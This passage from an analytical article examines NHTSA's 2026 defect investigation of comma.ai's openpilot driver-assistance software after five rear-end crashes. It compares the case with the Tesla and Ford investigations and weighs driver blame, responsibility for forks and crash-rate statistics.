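| Late crash reports (AQ25002) | Compliance with the Standing General Order | Opened in August 2025 |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic law (PE25012) | Red lights, wrong-way driving | Opened on 7 October 2025 |
| Ford BlueCruise (PE24012, then EA25001) | Crashes into stationary vehicles at night | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in January 2025 |

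NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The investigation covered about 765,000 cars. NHTSA upgraded it in June 2022 and broadened it to examine whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall.

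NHTSA published its reasoning when it closed the case. It had reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 and set aside about half because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not involved. The remaining 467 included 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. In the others, the car left the road, either because the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering or because the surface was slippery. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and appeared to involve foreseeable driver misuse.

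The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a system that would operate almost anywhere with weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. It called this combination unusual in the industry. The agency had made the same argument in the 2016 bulletin and the letter to Hotz, but now had several hundred crashes to support it. Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible, as comma.ai's do, but this did not prevent a recall.

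NHTSA opened the recall query on the same day, because cars with the update had continued to crash. Part of the remedy was also optional, and drivers could easily reverse it.

The other Tesla cases concern Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable system, which is still Level 2 in the cars people own. Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could run stop signs and break speed limits. In the visibility case, NHTSA is investigating whether the cars detect when glare or fog has degraded their cameras and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the upgrade of that investigation. Tesla has since updated the detection system, and NHTSA (2026) plans to examine how well the new version works and which cars can receive it, along with six more recent incidents that may be related.

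The traffic-law case began with many owner complaints, and NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 44 of them by number. The case covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 incidents, none of them fatal, according to *NHTSA Launches New Tesla Investigation*, a newsletter article.

The audit concerns Tesla's crash reporting, so it affects how far anyone can trust the crash data. Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. It sent many of them in a single batch. When NHTSA (2025) opened the audit, it noted that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault. Even Tesla, which has perhaps the best crash data in the industry, has trouble reporting on time.

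### How the companies compare

| | Tesla | Ford | comma.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet under investigation | About 2.9 million cars in the traffic-law case | About 129,000 cars | About 30,000 devices |
| Crash data | Sent from the car, mainly when air bags or similar devices fire | Learned of two fatal crashes weeks late | Devices upload drives by default, but owners can turn this off |
| Who chooses the software | Tesla | Ford | The owner |
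| Product name | Autopilot, Full Self-Driving | BlueCruise | openpilot |
| Likely form of a recall | Update over the air | Update over the air or at a dealer | Update to comma.ai's own software, or repair or replacement of the device |

Control over software is the most important difference. When Tesla agrees to a recall, it can update the software in nearly every affected car within weeks. comma.ai can do that only for owners who run its own version of openpilot. NHTSA can order comma.ai to fix the devices it sold, but the agency would find it much harder to get a fix made to a fork that volunteers write and give away, since there may be no company with the money or customer records to carry out a recall.

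comma.ai may be better placed than Ford was to learn what happened in a crash, because it set out from the beginning to collect driving data. That advantage is smaller for owners who turn off uploads or run a fork that the company has banned from its servers.

NHTSA wrote in 2024 that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to expect more of the system than it can do. The same criticism would apply to "openpilot", which suggests a similar capability. BlueCruise has a more modest name but was still involved in two similar crashes.

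NHTSA treated comma.ai more strictly at first. It sent the company a special order before comma.ai had sold anything, whereas Tesla had been selling Autopilot for a year. Since 2021, the two companies have had the same reporting duties, and NHTSA has opened investigations on similar evidence. It opened them after 11 crashes for Tesla, two for Ford and five for comma.ai. In all three cases, cars using driver assistance had hit stopped or slow vehicles. Tesla has faced much more enforcement, but it has about a hundred times as many cars.

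### Why did the comma.ai investigation take until 2026?

comma.ai has sold complete devices since at least 2019, and no public defect investigation followed for years. There are two obvious explanations: the company was too small to produce many crashes, or its legal form, with blank hardware and free software, kept NHTSA away.

NHTSA's Autopilot figures give a rough idea of how many crashes to expect from a fleet as small as comma.ai's. The agency found 211 frontal crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe, among about two million Teslas over about five years. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 30,000 would have about three over the same period. comma.ai's fleet was much smaller for most of its history, with only about 700 daily users in 2019, so the expected number was close to zero for several years. This suggests that NHTSA would have had little to investigate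 until recently. The estimate is crude because people who buy a comma device probably use it more than the average Tesla owner uses Autopilot, and nobody has a complete count for either company. It also can't show whether openpilot is safer or more dangerous than Autopilot.

The evidence for the second explanation is weak. NHTSA named comma.ai in the Standing General Order five years before it opened the 2026 investigation, and it defined software as equipment in the same document. The investigation covers openpilot itself as well as the devices. An agency that thought free software was beyond its reach would probably have done none of this. The legal form may have made some officials hesitate before 2021, but there is no public evidence that it did.

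Comma.ai's practice of selling its product as an add-on may have delayed the investigation for a more practical reason. When a Toyota with a comma device on the windscreen crashes, a police officer may not know what the device does or think to mention it. NHTSA learned of the five crashes partly through a consumer complaint and by contacting police, as Lambert reported, so company reports alone did not give it all the information.

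## What is NHTSA investigating in 2026, and does the driver's responsibility answer it?

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007. It covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. ODI collects crash records and test data, then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

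ODI listed five crashes. Three people died in two of them, and 11 others were injured, some seriously, in four of the five. Some press totals are higher, such as the 14 injuries in Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026), which include the three deaths.

ODI compiled the list from crash reports filed under the Standing General Order, a consumer complaint and its own calls to police. Lambert quotes ODI's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", which had stopped, were moving slowly or were merging.

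ODI has not yet established that openpilot was driving in all five crashes. It has confirmed only that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and a device can be on while the human does all the driving. What openpilot controls when engaged also varies by car. It handles both steering and speed in some models, but in others it only steers, and the carmaker's adaptive cruise control keeps the distance and brakes. If a car of the second kind fails to brake, the fault may be Toyota's or Honda's. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese car-industry analysis, points out that investigators will have to settle this for each crash separately.

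Investigators may not have good records to work from. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticises NHTSA and the Department of Transportation for never setting requirements on what these systems must record. The NTSB is a separate federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls.

### The crashes

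The best documented crash happened just before 8:30 pm on 1 February 2026, on Interstate 10 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 in the left lane ran into the back of an empty, marked police car, which had its emergency lights on because officers were dealing with an earlier crash. Both rear passengers in the Toyota died, and the driver and front passenger had moderate injuries, according to Louisiana State Police's *Two Killed in Ascension Parish Crash on Interstate 10* (2026).

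The police did not mention a comma device. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that TechCrunch made the connection after its reporters noticed that the police account matched an entry in NHTSA's crash data. comma.ai had itself reported that crash to NHTSA, and wrote that the device "appears to have been running" third-party software. The software was apparently FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot.

On 12 August police arrested the driver on two counts of vehicular homicide while driving under the influence. They allege that he had taken MDMA, according to WBRZ's *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA during fatal Ascension Parish* (2026).

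A 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway in September 2025 at about 82 miles an hour, causing serious injuries. The details come from Honda, which cited a police report and lawsuit documents. Honda said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. If both speeds are right, the car hardly slowed before the crash, so neither the driver, openpilot, nor Honda's own systems braked effectively. Honda has an interest in pointing to the driver and someone else's add-on, but a police report is a reasonable source on both.

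In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla with openpilot hit a stopped sedan near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph. 汽车商业评论's account does not cover the driver's condition.

The second fatal crash is still unidentified. It must have killed one person, since two of the three deaths were in Louisiana. Lambert describes only one of the four public crash reports as fatal, so the missing report probably covers the second fatal crash.

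Neither comma.ai nor Hotz had replied to TechCrunch's questions by 27 September. The case still seems to be at its first stage, since the ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list, opened between 23 October and 19 November, include no upgrade of PE26007.

### The case for blaming the drivers

comma.ai has a good argument that the drivers caused these crashes. It tells every user to stay alert and be ready to take over, and it warns about this hazard in particular. According to its website, vehicles in the same lane that are not moving can impair openpilot's adaptive cruise control. It also discloses that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it brakes.

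The international standard that comma.ai cites for adaptive cruise control limits braking to about 3.5 metres per second squared at motorway speeds. At that rate, a car travelling at 82 miles an hour needs about 190 metres to stop, compared with about 85 metres with the brakes fully applied on a dry road. So even if openpilot had detected a stationary car 120 metres ahead, it could not have stopped in time within that limit, but an alert driver who reacted quickly probably could have. comma.ai designed the system assuming a driver would be there to do this.

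The drivers' conduct also counts in comma.ai's favour. A police car with flashing lights is very easy to see. If the allegations are true, one driver was on drugs and another was asleep at 80 miles an hour. Both would have been breaking the law even in a car without driver assistance, and people in that state hit stopped vehicles in ordinary cars too.

In Louisiana, the software was apparently not comma.ai's own release. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) says the forks in this case get around some of the official version's safety limits. That may be too broad, since nobody has shown which limits, if any, FrogPilot had changed in that car.

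NHTSA accepts part of this argument. In 2022 it said that the law in every state makes the human responsible for how the car is driven (Fortune, 2022).

### Why the driver's fault does not settle the question

NHTSA made that statement while upgrading its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It made a similar one in October 2025, when it opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving and traffic law. The agency wrote in the opening document, reproduced on the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* page, that "the driver remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle". It still opened the investigation, after incidents that by its count included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

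A driver can be responsible for a crash and the device can still be defective, because two bodies of law apply. State traffic and criminal law cover the driver's conduct, while the federal defect statute covers whether the product creates an unreasonable risk in the hands of the people who will actually use it. A Louisiana jury could convict the RAV4's driver of vehicular homicide, and NHTSA could still find the device defective. Neither decision would bind the other. Civil courts can also divide the blame for one crash between a driver and a manufacturer.

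The defect standard covers foreseeable abuse by owners, and NHTSA applied it to distracted drivers in its 2016 bulletin. So comma.ai can't answer the investigation just by showing that a driver ignored the instructions. It would have to show that the driver's behaviour was not foreseeable, or that the product dealt with it adequately.

Inattention is foreseeable. Police1, a website for police officers, lists lessons from NHTSA's investigations of driver-assistance crashes, and the first two are that drivers rely too much on the technology and do not stay engaged. As Templeton warned in 2016, inattention gets worse as the system improves. Consumer Reports rated an earlier model, the comma two, highly in 2020, and a driver can use such a device pleasantly for hundreds of hours without ever coming up on a police car parked in the fast lane. As 汽车商业评论 argues, in ordinary driving people come to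 trust the system faster than they learn its limits.

The warning about stationary vehicles therefore helps comma.ai less than it appears to. Careful readers learn from it what to watch for, but a driver who has stopped watching the road gets no benefit from having read it. The warning also shows that the company knew of the weakness, as Hotz did in 2019.

After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California, federal crash investigators at the NTSB concluded that the automation's design was partly responsible and that the driver's inattention also played a role, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

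The closest parallel is the NTSB's 2026 report on two Ford crashes. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Ford in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked. Although the NTSB listed impaired driving among the causes, it also listed weak driver monitoring and the way Ford had implemented the system.

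But this reasoning must have a limit, because if a maker had to prevent every harm a reckless owner could cause, nobody could sell a Level 2 system, or perhaps even a car. A fairer test is whether the maker did what it reasonably could about the kinds of inattention it should expect. That test gives different results for the two crashes with reported driver problems.

Louisiana is the weaker case against comma.ai. A camera can detect closed eyes or a turned head much more easily than it can detect that a driver facing forwards with open eyes is on MDMA. ODI would need to know what the driver was doing in the last few seconds and whether FrogPilot had altered the monitoring.

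The Missouri crash is the stronger case because driver monitoring is meant to catch a sleeping driver. If openpilot was engaged and the driver was asleep, the system either failed to detect it, failed to wake the driver, or had no adequate response when the driver did not wake up. The monitoring may also have been off or modified, or the driver may have fallen asleep only a few seconds before the crash. The device's record of the drive, if it still exists, would probably show which of these happened.

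If the monitoring did work and the driver did not respond, what should happen next depends on the car. Where openpilot controls the speed, it can slow the car gradually while sounding the alarm. Where it only steers, it can do little more than warn the driver or stop steering, and if it stops steering at 80 miles an hour while the driver is asleep, it could easily cause a different crash.

A possible remedy is for comma.ai to restrict what openpilot does in cars that it cannot slow down. Openpilot can run on any road and accepts a set speed of up to 90 miles an hour, according to 快科技, though it does not recognise traffic lights or stop signs. NHTSA criticised Tesla's Autopilot because drivers could use it almost anywhere with weak checks on them. comma.ai's checks may well be better than Tesla's were, because they have used a camera for years. ODI has said it will evaluate the safeguards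 as well as the detection of other vehicles, so it should find out how good these checks are.

It also matters whether the carmaker's automatic emergency braking was active in these five cars. In 2019, openpilot disabled that system whenever it controlled the speed. If it did so in any of these cars, comma.ai had removed a protection that might have braked when the driver did not, and the driver's negligence would be a poor answer to that. If the system was active and also failed to react, comma.ai's position is much better.

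### Who is responsible for a fork?

Two identical-looking comma fours can run quite different software, and comma.ai's rules for forks do not guarantee what any one device runs. For each crash, ODI therefore has to determine which version was running, what its developers had changed, and whether the change affected the outcome.

汽车商业评论 suggests dividing responsibility by the origin of the faulty code. The fork's developers may be responsible if a feature they added caused the crash, but responsibility traces back to comma.ai if the cause was something the fork inherited, such as the driving model or the safety code. This is sensible, and it means that the presence of FrogPilot in the Louisiana crash doesn't by itself clear comma.ai. A fork that changes the display and some comfort settings would probably miss a parked car for the same reasons as the original.

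It is harder to apply when the fault comes from a fork's changes combined with comma.ai's model. A fork might raise a speed limit or relax a warning, exposing a weakness in the model that the official settings had mostly hidden. Each side could then truthfully say that its own part would have been acceptable without the other's.

comma.ai also made the device. It sells hardware that accepts any software the owner chooses, and it knows that many owners choose forks, since it publishes rules for them. NHTSA could argue that a fork with weak monitoring is therefore a foreseeable use of the device, in the same way that a distracted driver is. The obvious objection is that computer makers don't answer for every program their customers install. But a laptop doesn't steer a car, and comma.ai sells this computer for that purpose. The argument is plausible, but it goes further than anything NHTSA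 has had to defend so far in its driver-assistance cases, because Tesla and Ford control which software runs on their cars.

comma.ai's wording in the Louisiana report is a problem in its own right. The device "appears" to have been running third-party code. A company that relies on the difference between its software and other people's needs to be able to tell them apart after a crash. It could do this without banning forks, for example by having the device keep a protected record of the installed version and of when the system was engaged. Stricter measures, such as blocking unapproved versions, would make a recall easier to carry out, but they would take away much of what attracts owners and volunteer developers to the product.

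### Three deaths in 400 million miles

Companies in this position tend to cite their mileage. Tesla answered the NTSB's finding on the fire engine crash by pointing to the billions of miles its customers had driven on Autopilot. comma.ai could do the same, because its website claims more than 400 million miles.

Three deaths in 400 million miles is 0.75 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with an average of a little above one for all US driving in recent years. This difference is very weak evidence that openpilot is safer than ordinary driving.

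Three deaths are too few to compare the death rate reliably with the average. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes rates far below and far above the average. The true uncertainty is larger, because two of the three people died in the same car.

The count is also probably incomplete. It includes only the crashes in this investigation, all of which involved a vehicle in the same lane, so it would leave out a comma-equipped car that ran off the road or a crash that nobody connected with the device. Consumer Reports noted that Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a social media post, and the NTSB has concluded that nobody can be sure the Level 2 crash data are complete. Two more deaths would bring comma.ai's rate to 1.25.

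The mileage has problems of its own:

- The investigation covers the three latest models, but a running total probably includes miles from older devices. If half of the miles came from those, the rate for the newer ones would be 1.5.
- Some of the miles may be ones that the human drove while the device was merely switched on.
- Forks make both numbers uncertain. Without the Louisiana crash, the rate falls to 0.25, but then the miles driven on forks should come out as well, and there is no public figure for them.

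Finally, the national average is the wrong benchmark. It includes city streets, country roads, motorcycles, pedestrians and old cars without air bags. People use openpilot mostly for long stretches of motorway, where deaths per mile are much lower, and in fairly recent cars. A useful benchmark would be the same models on the same roads, driven by similar people using only the carmaker's driver assistance. comma.ai may have enough data to attempt the openpilot half of that comparison.

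A good result would not end the investigation, because NHTSA only has to show that a product has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, not that it is more dangerous than the average car. openpilot could prevent many crashes by keeping tired drivers in their lanes and still have a defect in how it handles a stopped car when the driver isn't looking.
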